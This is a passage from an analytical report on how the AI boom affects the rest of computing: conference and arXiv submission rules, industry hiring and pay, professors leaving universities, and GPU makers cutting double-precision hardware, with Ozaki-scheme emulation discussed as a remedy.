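Here *a* is the distance between the paper and its author's interests, which stands for quality, and *b* is the distance between the paper and the reviewer's taste. Scientists whose tastes are close to the paper's topic are more likely to be chosen as reviewers. The model then multiplies each scientist's chance of reviewing the paper by 1 + *ρk*, where *k* is the number of papers that scientist submitted in the round and *ρ* is the strength of the rule. The table shows the effect of this multiplier at the average submission rates, ignoring topic.

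| Strength *ρ* | Weight of a prolific scientist | Weight of any other scientist | Prolific five's share of all weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 61 | 7 | 31% |
| 15 | 301 | 31 | 34% |

With a stronger rule, accepted papers clustered more tightly around the tastes of the prolific five. Much of this result follows from the model's settings. A paper loses 7.5 times as many points for a given distance from the reviewer's taste as for the same distance from its author's interests, so taste counts far more than quality. The prolific scientists also start with nearly the same taste. If their tastes varied as much as everyone else's, giving them more papers to review would be less likely to favour one kind of work. Lu and colleagues chose the settings by hand and offer the model as an illustration of what could happen, not a prediction.

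The prolific five write 34% of all submissions, so under the strongest rule they do about as much reviewing as their submissions require. Supporters could reasonably call this fair. Lu and colleagues object that sharing the work fairly can also concentrate influence over what gets accepted.

Actual rules do not tie reviewing to submissions this closely. At ICLR, one qualified author can meet the reviewing requirement for several papers, and Arbuzov and colleagues report that about a fifth of the 2026 submissions had no qualified reviewer among their authors. ICLR's rule for 2027 may matter more to researchers from other fields. An author who has never published at a major venue can submit only one paper that has no qualified reviewer among its authors. In Arbuzov and colleagues' simulation, this rule blocked only 3.6% of papers, but authors in their first cycle led 76% of the blocked papers.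 A networking researcher writing a first AI paper could face the same restriction, depending on which venues ICLR counts as major.

### arXiv's limits

Theorists can ignore ICLR's rules, but they would find it hard to avoid arXiv. Researchers in mathematics, physics and computing post papers there, usually before peer review. Volunteer moderators check that each submission is research and belongs in its category.

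In late 2025 arXiv began accepting survey articles and position papers in computer science only after peer review, because AI tools had made them easy to produce in bulk. The Decoder reports that such papers were never an official content type and that moderators had accepted them at their discretion. The change did not affect ordinary research papers. But it covers all of computer science, so a survey of database indexing must also pass peer review first, even if surveys of language models made up most of the bulk submissions.

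In January 2026 arXiv began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established author, and in May it announced one-year bans for submitting careless AI output, according to Gault (2026). arXiv's scientific director told CERN Courier (2026) that a ban requires "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", such as citations of papers that don't exist.

Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each submitter to two new papers a month, with at most three under consideration at a time. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), which announced the limit, reports that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The monthly total roughly doubled in eight years, then roughly doubled again in two. The September 2026 submissions also led to almost 9,000 support tickets, about one for every four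 or five papers. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and works out how many papers an author using AI might reasonably write.

闻乐 (2026) explains in the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI that the limit covers all subjects together and that a rejected paper still uses up one of the two places. The limit applies only to the person who submits the paper, not to the co-authors. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get round it by taking turns to submit. *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026), in Times Higher Education, reports that arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in the limit's first month. There might have been more without the limit, and one month is too short to judge its effect.

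Few theorists finish more than two papers a month, so delays probably hurt them more than the limit does. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault that a small proportion of authors take up a disproportionate share of moderators' time, and that good papers can wait days or weeks as a result. Avasthi (2026) objects that the limit lets volunteers' time determine how much science enters the record, when AI tools allow one person to do more genuine research. The limit does hold back someone who works alone and quickly. Without it, though, papers would still have to wait for volunteers, and slower authors would be in the same queue.

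### AI as a subject and as a writing tool

Submissions can rise because more people study AI, or because AI helps people write papers on any subject. Only the first is a shift of research towards AI.

The earlier growth in submissions came from more research about AI. NeurIPS submissions rose from about 1,700 in 2014 to 9,122 in 2021, before ChatGPT made AI writing tools common. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that the number of AI papers grew because there were more authors, not because each author wrote more papers. Boboris reports that submissions per author to archives have risen sharply more recently. AI tools would produce that pattern, but we can't tell from the counts whether people are writing faster or doing research faster.

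arXiv's category for AI grew more than sixfold between 2024 and 2026, while the archive as a whole doubled, according to 闻乐. For that category to account for the whole increase, it would have needed nearly 4,000 submissions in September 2024, almost a fifth of the archive. Other categories grew as well, and an interest in AI as a subject is an unlikely explanation for more papers in, say, pure mathematics. The faster growth of the AI category is ambiguous, because its authors may also be the keenest users of AI tools.

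The cause of ICLR's latest jump is also unclear. If the number of reviewed papers had kept growing by 54% a year, as it did from 2023 to 2025, ICLR would have had about 26,400 for 2027, some 14,000 fewer than it did. Arbuzov and colleagues say their data provide no test of whether writing tools caused the excess, and a surge of resubmitted papers could have had the same effect. Writing tools would be the more likely cause if submissions to systems and theory conferences also jumped over the same months. If those submissions hardly grew, AI's popularity as a subject would explain more of the rise.

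## Company laboratories, pay and departing professors

Companies employ many of the world's computing researchers and can pay AI specialists more than any university can. Some have also paid large groups to work on operating systems, databases, networks and theory. The AI boom could harm those areas if companies closed these groups or moved them to AI products. It could also harm them indirectly if companies hired away AI professors and departments used scarce faculty positions to replace them.

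### What company laboratories contributed

Many of computing's basic tools came from company laboratories. Ken Thompson and Dennis Ritchie wrote the Unix operating system at Bell Labs, which belonged to the telephone company AT&T. IBM's researchers devised the relational model, which stores information in linked tables, and the query language SQL. Researchers at Xerox invented Ethernet, the usual way to wire computers into a local network. These laboratories also employed theorists, who cost little compared with a company's development budget.

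Companies also support research at universities. They give professors gifts of money, usually without a contract for particular results, and take doctoral students as summer interns. An intern who studies databases or networks can see how a system behaves with millions of users, which is very hard to reproduce at a university. Some companies also offer joint posts with universities, which let a professor teach for part of the week and work for the company for the rest.

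Company support for computing research was insecure well before the present AI boom. When Microsoft closed a laboratory in 2014, a columnist in Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computer scientists, recalled the hard times of the 1990s.

### Microsoft's Silicon Valley laboratory

On 18 September 2014, researchers learned that Microsoft's Silicon Valley laboratory would close the next day. The laboratory worked mainly on distributed computing, in which many machines share a task, but also on privacy, security, computer architecture and theory, according to CRA's *The Closing of MSR Silicon Valley* (2014). In Computational Complexity's *Goodbye MSR-SVC* (2014), the theorist Lance Fortnow counted 50 researchers there, 15 of them in theory. Bailis put the number at 75 in *MSR Silicon Valley Systems Projects I Have Loved* (2014).

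Bailis, who worked on databases, singled out two of the laboratory's systems for spreading a computation over many machines, Dryad and DryadLINQ. MapReduce, the popular method at the time, allowed only two kinds of step, one that applied the same operation to every piece of the data and one that combined the results. Dryad let programmers connect many different steps in a graph without loops, and DryadLINQ let them write something close to an ordinary query. Fortnow recalled visiting the laboratory when Cynthia Dwork was starting to think about differential privacy, a way of adding random noise to statistics so that they reveal very little about any one person.

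Microsoft attributed the closure to company-wide cuts, not to AI. In *Microsoft Open Letter to Academic Research Community*, Harry Shum, the executive responsible for research, wrote that every part of the company had to share in 18,000 job cuts as it adapted to a "mobile-first, cloud-first world". He added that Microsoft Research still had more than 1,000 people.

Theorists felt the loss most, and 28 researchers signed an open letter asking Microsoft to limit the damage. IEEE Spectrum's *Scientific Community Blasts Microsoft for Closing of Silicon Valley Lab* reports that they objected partly to the timing. Universities hire on a yearly cycle, so many of the laid-off researchers had no prospect of an academic job until September 2015, and few other employers did such fundamental work. Welsh (2014), who had left a Harvard professorship for Google, saw no evidence that Microsoft had been harsh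 and thought that layoffs sometimes work that way. Several of the laboratory's systems researchers stayed in their field by starting a new laboratory at the software company VMware. A company can evidently close a strong systems and theory laboratory even when it has no AI boom to fund.

### Reorganisations since 2025

The large technology companies have cut jobs while spending heavily on AI, but it is hard to find a recent case of cuts that clearly fell on computing research outside AI.

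In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs in its AI division. The cuts reached FAIR, its long-standing laboratory for open AI research, but spared the newer team that builds its most advanced models. Managers said they wanted smaller teams that could decide faster. In January 2026 Meta also laid off more than 1,000 people at Reality Labs, its virtual reality division, according to Palazzolo, a reporter at The Information. Meta said it was shifting money from virtual worlds to wearable devices. Reality Labs has employed specialists in graphics, displays and human-computer interaction, so this cut is more likely than the first to have hurt research outside AI. It is unclear how many of those who left were researchers.

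If a Financial Times investigation is right, specialised AI for biology has lost researchers to other kinds of AI at Google. The company's DeepMind laboratory built AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins and won two of its makers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Over the following two years Google broke up the team, according to the investigation, as summarised in 爱范儿's *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026), a Chinese article on AI and universities. By July 2026, most of the original authors had new assignments, and nearly a quarter of the core full-time authors had left Google. Some who stayed went to enzyme design, genomics or nuclear fusion, and others to research agents built on Gemini, Google's general-purpose model. John Jumper, one of the Nobel laureates, spent time on a team improving AI's ability to write code before leaving for Anthropic. Google's head of AI for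 science, Pushmeet Kohli, replied that the science teams had widened their work without changing direction.

In March 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, promised people and computing power for a "superintelligence mission" (Microsoft, *Announcing Copilot leadership update*). In July the company cut about 4,800 jobs, or 2.1% of its workforce, mostly in its commercial and Xbox organisations (Ramel, 2026, *Microsoft Restructures Workforce, Eliminates About 4,800 Positions*). Microsoft denied that AI was replacing these workers (Fox Business, *Microsoft cuts 4,800 positions, insists jobs 'not being replaced by AI'*), but AI may still have competed with them for money. The company expected to spend $190 billion in 2026, about 61% more than the year before, with much of it going to AI infrastructure (Axios, 2026, *Microsoft overhauls Xbox amid broader cuts*). In October, Stiffler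 (2026, *Microsoft executives Peter Lee, president of Microsoft Science, and EVP Ryan Roslansky*) reported that Peter Lee, a former head of Microsoft Research, is also leaving the company, though one executive's departure is weak evidence of what will happen to the researchers.

Oracle, which built its business on databases, offers the clearest link between AI spending and lost jobs. It cut 21,000 jobs while planning about $70 billion in net capital spending for one year, according to TechRepublic's *Oracle Cuts 21,000 Jobs as It Rebuilds Around AI*. The Decoder attributes the cuts to Oracle's AI investments, which had pushed it into debt, and cites analysts' estimate that eliminating 20,000 to 30,000 positions could free as much as $10 billion in cash. The only reason Oracle gave dismissed staff was "current business needs". These figures cover the whole company and don't show how many of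 the lost jobs were in research.

Layoffs are also a poor guide to changes inside a laboratory, because a company that wants fewer people on general storage and more on storage for AI training can reassign them. Microsoft moved more than 4,000 employees into new roles in the year before its July cuts, and some may have been researchers. A reassigned researcher would still work on systems, but on problems that AI products create, and might not publish the results. Detecting such shifts would require following the papers of named researchers in company laboratories over several years.

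### From university to company

In 2011, 40.9% of new AI PhD graduates joined companies and 41.6% took academic jobs. By 2022, 70.7% joined companies and 20% took academic jobs, according to Stanford HAI figures reproduced by 爱范儿. *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure* (Taufer, Mihalcea et al., 2025) cites the rise in the share joining companies as a danger to the training of the next generation. Because the academic share halved, the number of AI PhD graduates would have had to double for as many to enter universities as before.

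Graduates in other areas of computing also join companies in large numbers. In CRA's 2025 figures, 61% of US computing graduates with a known first job joined a company. If AI graduates made up 28% of that group and 71% of them joined companies, the figure for everyone else was about 57%. This estimate mixes data from different years, but it suggests that joining a company is common across computing and especially common in AI.

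*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) followed 42,000 AI researchers in the United States by matching paper authors to the employment records that firms file for unemployment insurance. These records made it possible to track people who stopped publishing, which studies based on papers alone cannot do. The study classed people as AI researchers if they had published more in AI or a neighbouring topic than in any other field. Companies employed 48% of these researchers in 2001 and 68% in 2019.

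The number of AI researchers in universities probably grew even as industry's share rose, though far more slowly than the number in companies. Akcigit and colleagues count about 7,500 AI researchers in industry in the decade to 2010 and 18,000 from 2011 to 2021. If industry's share was 48% in the first period and 68% in the second, universities had about 8,100 AI researchers and then about 8,500. The true share for most of those years lay between 48% and 68%, which would make the university figure lower in the first period and higher in the second.

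The yearly rate at which AI researchers left universities for companies rose from 2.2% to 3.4% over the 2010s and early 2020s. Anyone who has published a paper and draws a university wage counts as an academic researcher, so the rate includes such doctoral students who graduate and join a company like Google, as well as professors. Among people under 40, who include most of the students, the rate rose from about 4.4% in 2010 to 6.6% in 2021. After 2017 the growth came from moves to firms with at least 1,000 employees and 20 years in business, while moves to smaller or younger firms stayed flat.

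Akcigit and colleagues also measured what happens to a researcher's output. They compared people who moved to companies with people who moved between universities, three years before and after the change, so that both groups had shown a willingness to leave a job. Their model estimates effects on a logarithmic scale. A coefficient *β* corresponds to a proportional change of e^*β* − 1, which gives

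- papers: e^(−1.04) − 1 = −65%
- patents: e^(1.84) − 1 = +530%.

Researchers who move to companies for good may have been planning to publish less anyway, so the move may not explain the whole drop. Whatever the cause, academic researchers lose something, because other scientists can read papers freely while patents restrict who may use an invention. Companies have also become less open about their models. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic no longer disclose the size of their training data or how much computing they used, according to a 2026 Stanford report that The Information cites.

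*Building the AI-Forward Research University* (Kothari, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites the latest AI Index in reporting that companies now produce over 90% of notable AI models. In the early 2010s, academic laboratories built about 65% of large machine-learning models on their own. Notable models are those that somebody judged important, and building them takes a great deal of hardware. By contrast, companies' share of AI papers rose only from 27% to 32% over the two decades that Akcigit and colleagues studied.

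Universities could draw opposite conclusions about whom to hire. Kothari and colleagues, who work or write for the consultancy BCG, estimate that about 10 universities worldwide can compete with companies on the most advanced models. Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that universities shouldn't try, and should concentrate on judging and preserving knowledge. A dean who agrees might hire next in theory or databases, where professors need less equipment. Taufer and colleagues want more public money for basic AI research, because companies have little reason to pursue ideas they can't sell. In their view, some areas of AI are as neglected as parts of systems research.

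### Pay

The highest-paid AI researchers now earn several times as much in companies as in universities. The table gives Akcigit and colleagues' figures for yearly earnings at the 99th percentile, in thousands of 2015 dollars.

| | Companies, 2001 | Universities, 2001 | Gap | Companies, 2021 | Universities, 2021 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 595 | 301 | 294 | 1,940 | 392 | 1,548 |
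| All scientists | 840 | 400 | 440 | 1,300 | 530 | 770 |

In 2001 the best-paid AI researchers earned less than the best-paid scientists generally, even in companies. Over twenty years the pay gap between companies and universities grew by 75% for all scientists and more than fivefold for AI researchers. The figure for all scientists covers every science, including AI, so it doesn't measure the rest of computing separately. But if database and security researchers resemble scientists in general, universities face much weaker competition for them than for AI researchers.

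The table excludes the value of unexercised stock options and ends before ChatGPT's release. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years. *AI companies are throwing big money at newly minted PhDs* (Sternlicht, 2025) describes a University of Chicago student with no professional experience who left the doctoral programme for a "high six-figure" offer from ByteDance. The same article gives the average professor's salary as $155,000. By January 2026 the established AI companies were reportedly using cash packages in the high six and seven figures to attract and keep staff (Fortune, 2026). These figures show how high pay can go rather than what a typical AI graduate earns, because reporters hear about exceptional offers.

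High pay has not stopped staff from leaving AI companies. Four co-founders of the AI start-up Thinking Machines left within a year, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026), and in the same summer Google lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and Jumper to Anthropic. Universities are competing for staff in a market where companies with billions of dollars also struggle to keep people.

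### Professors leaving in 2026

Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said that the number of professors leaving rose sharply in 2026 and that the consequences were far more serious than most people realised. The Information reported his remarks, and 张 summarised the reporting for Chinese readers in *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*. The departures named in the summary include three professors who worked on machine learning. Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford and Bo Li of the University of Illinois went to Meta in July, and Rahul Jain of the University of Southern California joined Google DeepMind on leave in March.

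Computing as a whole has still lost only a small share of its professors to companies. The Atlantic's rough count, reported by 爱范儿, found at least 80 current or former professors at four leading AI companies. Even if all 80 came from the departments that CRA follows, they would be only 2.4% of the tenure-track professors there. Some clearly came from elsewhere, because the companies also recruit mathematicians, physicists, economists and philosophers. Moves to companies made up only 7.5% of the faculty losses in CRA's 2025 survey, though the survey predates the 2026 departures. The effect on a single department can still be serious, for example if it loses three of its eight machine-learning professors.

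A 2023 article in Science by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported that companies' hiring of AI professors had risen eightfold since 2006. Kothari and colleagues cite this figure and add that the number of AI research faculty stayed essentially flat over the same period. Chen and colleagues found that the number of AI professors nearly doubled in the decade to 2024. The two results cover different years and may define AI faculty differently, but neither shows academic AI shrinking. The eightfold figure also doesn't show how many professors moved, because a rise from 5 a year to 40 and a rise from 50 to 400 are both eightfold.

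Professors can sometimes keep their university posts while working for a company. Akcigit and colleagues found that second jobs became more common among academic AI researchers from 2017 to 2021. By 2025, Anasse Bari of New York University thought joint posts were declining because companies were paying for full-time commitment, but other professors Sternlicht interviewed saw no change. These accounts could be consistent if the earlier growth later reversed, or if companies treat well-known professors differently from the rest.

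A professor on leave usually keeps the post, so the department may be unable to advertise for a replacement. Gonzalez expects most of his colleagues on leave at AI companies to stay there, because it would be hard to give up the companies' resources and return to working with poorly equipped students. If he is right, some departments will hold posts for a year or two for professors who do not return.

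### How AI departures can reach other areas

Academic AI can take a growing share of posts and still be short of people. Suppose a department has 40 professors, 10 in AI and 30 in other areas. Three AI professors leave for companies, three professors in other areas retire, and the university approves four replacements. The department advertises three of the four posts (75%) in AI and one in operating systems. Once they are filled, AI is back to 10 professors, while the other areas have fallen from 30 to 28.

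In this example, the professors in other areas can fairly say that they bore the loss from the AI departures, while the AI professors can reply that their group did not grow even though demand for their courses rose. A count of job advertisements such as Wills's cannot show whether an AI post replaces a professor who left or expands the group. Moves to companies probably explain few of the AI posts he counted for 2026, but the latest departures could make replacement more important.

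When an AI professor leaves, other professors, some of whom may work mainly on systems or theory, have to take on the remaining doctoral students. Economists have linked earlier departures to fewer AI start-ups founded by students. But some universities can afford to expand AI despite the competition. Johns Hopkins is spending $2 billion over five years on an institute for data science and AI, with 750 doctoral students and more than 100 new tenure-track posts, according to Sternlicht. It had cut 2,000 workers the same year after losing $800 million in federal money. Those workers and the new professors were paid from different budgets, so the institute did not necessarily cause any of the cuts.

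Systems research may be particularly vulnerable to people leaving early. Ruff (2026) argues in *From Campus to Community Part Two* that successful open-source projects from universities needed someone to stay for years. One of her examples is Ceph, a system for storing data across many machines, which Sage Weil worked on as a graduate student. Others are Spark, which processes large datasets, and Ray, which distributes AI programs over many computers. Both came from Berkeley laboratories with five-year plans. Ruff, who chairs the Linux Foundation's board, thinks that AI hiring is eroding this stability. Her examples support her claim that such projects take time, but they all succeeded, so they can't show how many similar projects have failed because someone left.

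### Company money for universities

Businesses gave $188 million for universities' computing research in fiscal 2024, about a thousandth of what Microsoft alone expected to spend in 2026. Even a generous company programme is therefore unlikely to make up for a large federal cut, although it can matter a great deal to one research group.

Much of the new money is for work on AI. Kothari and colleagues list OpenAI, Microsoft, Salesforce and Amazon's cloud division among the companies expanding their work with universities through research funding, access to models and computing, and applied AI projects. The drug company Eli Lilly and Purdue University have a $250 million partnership for AI in drug discovery and manufacturing. Google is funding research on trustworthy AI at the University of Chicago. Kothari and colleagues were advising universities on AI, so they had no reason to look for gifts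 to compiler or database groups.

Such gifts do exist. The large companies also run award schemes, in which professors apply under a named topic, and the topics are wider than the partnerships above:

| Company scheme | Topics outside AI in recent years | AI topics |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Research Awards | Automated reasoning, cryptography, databases, sustainability | General AI, AI for information security |
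| Google's awards for early-career professors | Algorithms, networking, privacy, security, systems, human-computer interaction, quantum computing | Machine learning, language, machine perception |

Amazon supports research in automated reasoning and cryptography because it uses both to check and protect its cloud services. Companies have a practical reason to support areas their products depend on, regardless of research trends. This helps researchers who work on verifying software more than those who study the limits of computation.

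A list of topics doesn't show how much money each one gets, however. A company could keep all its calls open and give most of the money to AI, or fund a database proposal only if it served AI products. Counting awards by topic over ten years would be a start, since the companies publish many of the winners' names and project titles. The size of each award would be harder to find.

Kothari and colleagues warn that working closely with a company laboratory can lead a professor to leave the university sooner. A company's gift to an AI group might pay for several doctoral students but also bring their supervisor into contact with a future employer. The risk would be lower in databases or networking, where the gap between company and university pay is probably smaller.

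## Chip specifications and access to shared computers

AI companies can also affect other fields through the chips they buy. Scientists run many of their simulations on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out thousands of calculations at once. AI companies buy far more of these chips than scientists do and need a different kind of arithmetic. Space on a chip is limited, so adding circuits for AI leaves less room for the ones that simulations use.

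### Why simulations need more digits than AI

A computer stores each number in a fixed number of binary digits, or bits, and rounds off whatever doesn't fit. Double precision (FP64) uses 64 bits and keeps about 16 decimal digits. Single precision (FP32) keeps about seven, and FP8, an 8-bit format common in AI, keeps little more than one.

Rounding errors can add up over a long simulation. Suppose an ocean model stores a temperature of 15 °C in single precision, and the water should warm by 0.0000004 °C at each ten-minute step. Single-precision numbers near 15 are about 0.00000095 apart. The warming is less than half that gap, so the computer rounds the new temperature back to 15 every time. After a million steps, or about 19 years, the water should be 0.4 °C warmer, but the model shows no change. In double precision, the errors from a million roundings would add up to at most a billionth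 of a degree.

A programmer can avoid this error by storing the small changes separately. But finding every place where it matters is hard in a program that several generations of students have written.

Training a neural network tolerates rounding better. The training program adjusts the network's weights in small steps, each calculated from a random sample of the data. The sampling already makes every step inexact, so a little rounding adds few problems, and later steps can correct it. Any set of weights that performs well will do, whereas a simulation has to follow particular equations. Rounding can still erase small changes, as in the ocean model, so developers often keep a more precise copy of the weights. *The Rise of Low Precision Floating Point* (2026) cites work on training language models in 8-bit and even 4-bit formats. An 8-bit number needs an eighth of the memory of a 64-bit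 one, and the circuit that multiplies 8-bit numbers is less than an eighth the size.

### Where double precision fell

The table gives peak speeds per chip in trillions of operations a second, from the makers' specifications. Matrix units are circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers. The FP8 speeds leave out the doubling that makers advertise for data in which half the values are zero. The B200 and B300 speeds are an eighth of the totals for an eight-chip system. NVIDIA gives a slightly higher FP64 speed for its 72-chip racks, equal to 40 trillion operations a second per B200.

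| Chip | Maker | FP64, general units | FP64, matrix units | FP8 | Memory bandwidth, terabytes a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (2022) | NVIDIA | 34 | 67 | 1,979 | 3.35 |
| B200 (2024) | NVIDIA | 37 | 37 | 4,500 | 8 |
| B300 (2025) | NVIDIA | 1.25 | 1.25 | 4,500 | 8 |
| Rubin (2026) | NVIDIA | 33 | 200 (emulated) | 17,500 | 22 |
| MI300X (2023) | AMD | 81.7 | 163.4 | 2,615 | 5.3 |
| MI355X (2025) | AMD | 78.6 | 78.6 | 5,000 | 8 |
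| MI455X (2026) | AMD | 5 | 5 | 20,100 | 23.3 |
| MI430X (due 2027) | AMD | 288 | – | – | 23.3 |

The B300 has about 3% of the B200's double-precision speed. In Rubin, NVIDIA restored the double-precision speed of the general units, but only to roughly the level of the H100 four years earlier, while FP8 is almost nine times faster than on the H100. AMD has split its range into chips for AI and chips for science. The MI455X, for AI, has 6% of the MI355X's double-precision speed. AMD projects that the MI430X, for science, which has not yet shipped, will have 3.7 times the MI355X's double-precision speed. In 4-bit arithmetic, the MI430X will have less than a quarter of the MI455X's speed.

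Double-precision performance has therefore fallen relative to AI arithmetic on every chip except perhaps the MI430X, but in absolute terms it has collapsed only on the B300 and MI455X. Government laboratories can still choose other chips. AMD expects the MI430X to go into Discovery, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and two European machines. Los Alamos National Laboratory, the National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center in California and Germany's Leibniz Supercomputing Centre have chosen Rubin, according to NVIDIA (2026).

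### What faster memory is worth

AI demand has also helped simulations, because both need fast memory. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read and write its memory, rose more than sixfold from the H100 to Rubin, based on an earlier figure of 22 terabytes a second for Rubin. A newer NVIDIA page lists 19.2 terabytes a second, which would still be nearly six times the H100's bandwidth.

A standard estimate of how fast a calculation can run is

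speed = the smaller of (peak FP64 speed) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

where operations per byte means how much arithmetic the program does on each byte it fetches. Applied to the general units in the table above, the formula gives these upper limits, in trillions of operations a second.

| Operations per byte | H100 | B300 | Rubin | MI355X | MI455X | MI430X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
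| 1 | 3.4 | 1.25 | 22 | 8 | 5 | 23 |
| 5 | 17 | 1.25 | 33 | 40 | 5 | 117 |

A simulation that does little arithmetic on each byte should run much faster on Rubin than on an H100, although the two chips have almost the same double-precision speed. It would run more slowly on a B300.

Świrydowicz, Malaya and colleagues (2026), in *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems*, applied this kind of estimate to 131 measurements from 11 scientific programs and benchmarks. Memory limited most of them on current AMD chips. Arithmetic would become the limit for about 50 on Rubin and about 100 on the MI455X. They conclude that cutting double-precision performance would have consequences, even though memory is the usual bottleneck today.

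That is right, but a change of bottleneck doesn't always make a program slower. By the formula, Rubin is faster than the MI355X for programs that do fewer than about four operations per byte, while the MI455X falls behind the MI355X at only 0.6 operations per byte. Świrydowicz and colleagues all work for AMD and recommend its MI430X, which is a reason for caution, though they are as critical of AMD's MI455X as they are of Rubin.

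NVIDIA projects that four Rubin GPUs will run fluid-dynamics and oil-exploration programs three to four times as fast as four of its older Grace Hopper chips. In that comparison, each Rubin GPU can use up to 1,800 watts and each older chip up to 700. At those power levels, the work done per unit of energy would rise by only about 20% to 60%.

### Building double precision from small numbers

Programmers can also assemble a double-precision result from many low-precision ones. The best-known method is the Ozaki scheme, which multiplies matrices, or tables of numbers. It resembles long multiplication. If a machine could multiply only two-digit numbers, it could still work out 4,327 × 6,158 by splitting each number in two:

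43 × 61 × 10,000 + (43 × 58 + 27 × 61) × 100 + 27 × 58 = 26,645,666

The original scheme does this with whole matrices. It scales the entries and splits each matrix into slices that fit a low-precision format. The chip multiplies the slices without rounding, and the program adds the results. More slices give more accuracy, but *DGEMM without FP64 Arithmetic* (2025) notes that they also require more time and memory. With 8-bit integers, double-precision accuracy takes seven or eight slices per matrix and therefore up to 64 multiplications, although the program can skip those too small to matter.

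A second version, Ozaki II, uses remainders instead of slices. To multiply 17 by 23, for example, it can divide both by 7, 8 and 9 and keep only the remainders, which are 3, 1 and 8 for 17 and 2, 7 and 5 for 23. It then multiplies the matching pairs and takes remainders again, which gives 6, 7 and 4. Only one number below 7 × 8 × 9 = 504 leaves those remainders, and it is 391, the correct answer. For matrices, this takes one low-precision multiplication per divisor, and 15 or 16 divisors are enough for double-precision accuracy.

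According to *Mixed-Precision Computing for Scientific Discovery* (2026), NVIDIA includes the scheme in cuBLAS, its standard library for matrix arithmetic, so scientists don't have to write the code themselves.

Świrydowicz and colleagues timed Ozaki II on three GPUs. The table shows some of their results for square matrices, again in trillions of operations a second. The GB300 is a system built around the B300 chip.

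| GPU | Rows in each matrix | Ordinary FP64 | Emulated with 8-bit integers | Emulated with FP8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI355X | 1,024 | 38.3 | 6.7 | – |
| MI355X | 16,384 | 69.1 | 123.9 | – |
| B200 | 1,024 | 27.1 | 7.7 | 6.1 |
| B200 | 16,384 | 35.9 | 131.1 | 63.7 |
| GB300 | 1,024 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| GB300 | 16,384 | 1.1 | 8.9 | 63.8 |

For large matrices, emulating double precision with FP8 makes the GB300 58 times as fast as using its own double-precision circuits, and brings it close to the MI355X's ordinary double-precision speed. For small matrices, splitting and reassembling the numbers takes up most of the time, and emulation on the B200 and MI355X is several times slower than ordinary arithmetic. Emulation first relied on 8-bit integers, but the GB300 does poorly with them because NVIDIA cut those circuits too, by 96% between the B200 and the B300, after AI developers had moved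 to other formats.

Emulation was accurate in most of the tests. With enough divisors, the emulated results stayed close to the ordinary ones even for matrices that are very sensitive to small errors. The emulated results were also identical on all three GPUs, while the ordinary results varied.

The scheme did fail one test, in which Świrydowicz and colleagues multiplied the columns of one matrix by random powers of two and divided the matching rows of the other by the same amounts. This scaling leaves the true answer unchanged, and ordinary FP64 was unaffected. The emulated answers became less accurate as the powers grew, and were visibly wrong once the factors ranged up to about 2³⁴, or 17 billion. The entries in a row share one scaling factor, so small entries lose digits when the row also contains very large ones. A simulation that mixes pressures with tiny chemical concentrations could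 have this problem unless someone rescales the values first.

### The simulations that emulation doesn't suit

Many simulations do little matrix multiplication. A weather model mostly updates each point on a grid from its neighbours, and an engineering program often works with matrices that are nearly all zeros. Świrydowicz and colleagues tested 11 programs and benchmarks, and large matrix multiplications dominated only one. They conclude that the Ozaki scheme suits less than 10% of scientific computing. That estimate is weak because it rests on one case in 11, or 9%, and they chose the 11. They included no quantum chemistry programs, for example, though these often multiply large matrices.

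Memory is another obstacle. Multiplying two matrices with 40,960 rows each takes about 37.5 gigabytes in ordinary double precision, but 100 to 120 gigabytes with 8-bit integers and even more with FP8. According to *Ozaki scheme*, a note on the website of supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood, many simulations already fill the available memory. To gain the extra speed, a scientist might have to use a coarser grid or spread the work over more GPUs.

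Satoshi Matsuoka's *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (2026) makes the boldest case for emulation. Matsuoka points out that simulations leave a GPU's low-precision circuits idle, and argues that FP8 can replace double-precision hardware well beyond matrix multiplication. The paper reports that the Genesis Mission, the federal AI-for-science programme, has named Ozaki emulation as its fallback for work that needs FP64.

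Much depends on how many calculations programmers can turn into matrix multiplications. According to Lockwood's note, NVIDIA has found a way to simulate some fluids without the usual Fourier transforms, but each such change takes a specialist's time. In *The AI era is pulling FP64 hardware away from scientific HPC*, a discussion among Fortran programmers, Stefano worries about the effort for small or one-person teams. The Texas Advanced Computing Center is trying emulation on its Horizon system, according to The Next Platform's *Ozaki scheme* page. The center's users work in many sciences, so their results should be more informative than either chip maker's.

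Some scientists may be using more numerical precision than they need. *Compute System Organization for High Frequency High Order Wavefront Sensing and Control* (2026), a study of computers for correcting telescope optics, assumes double precision as a precaution because the effect of lower precision is poorly understood. It warns that AI chips are becoming less suited to this kind of work, but adds that research into lower precision could make the system cheaper and simpler. Few people had reason to do that research while double-precision hardware was plentiful.

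### Adapting to AI's hardware

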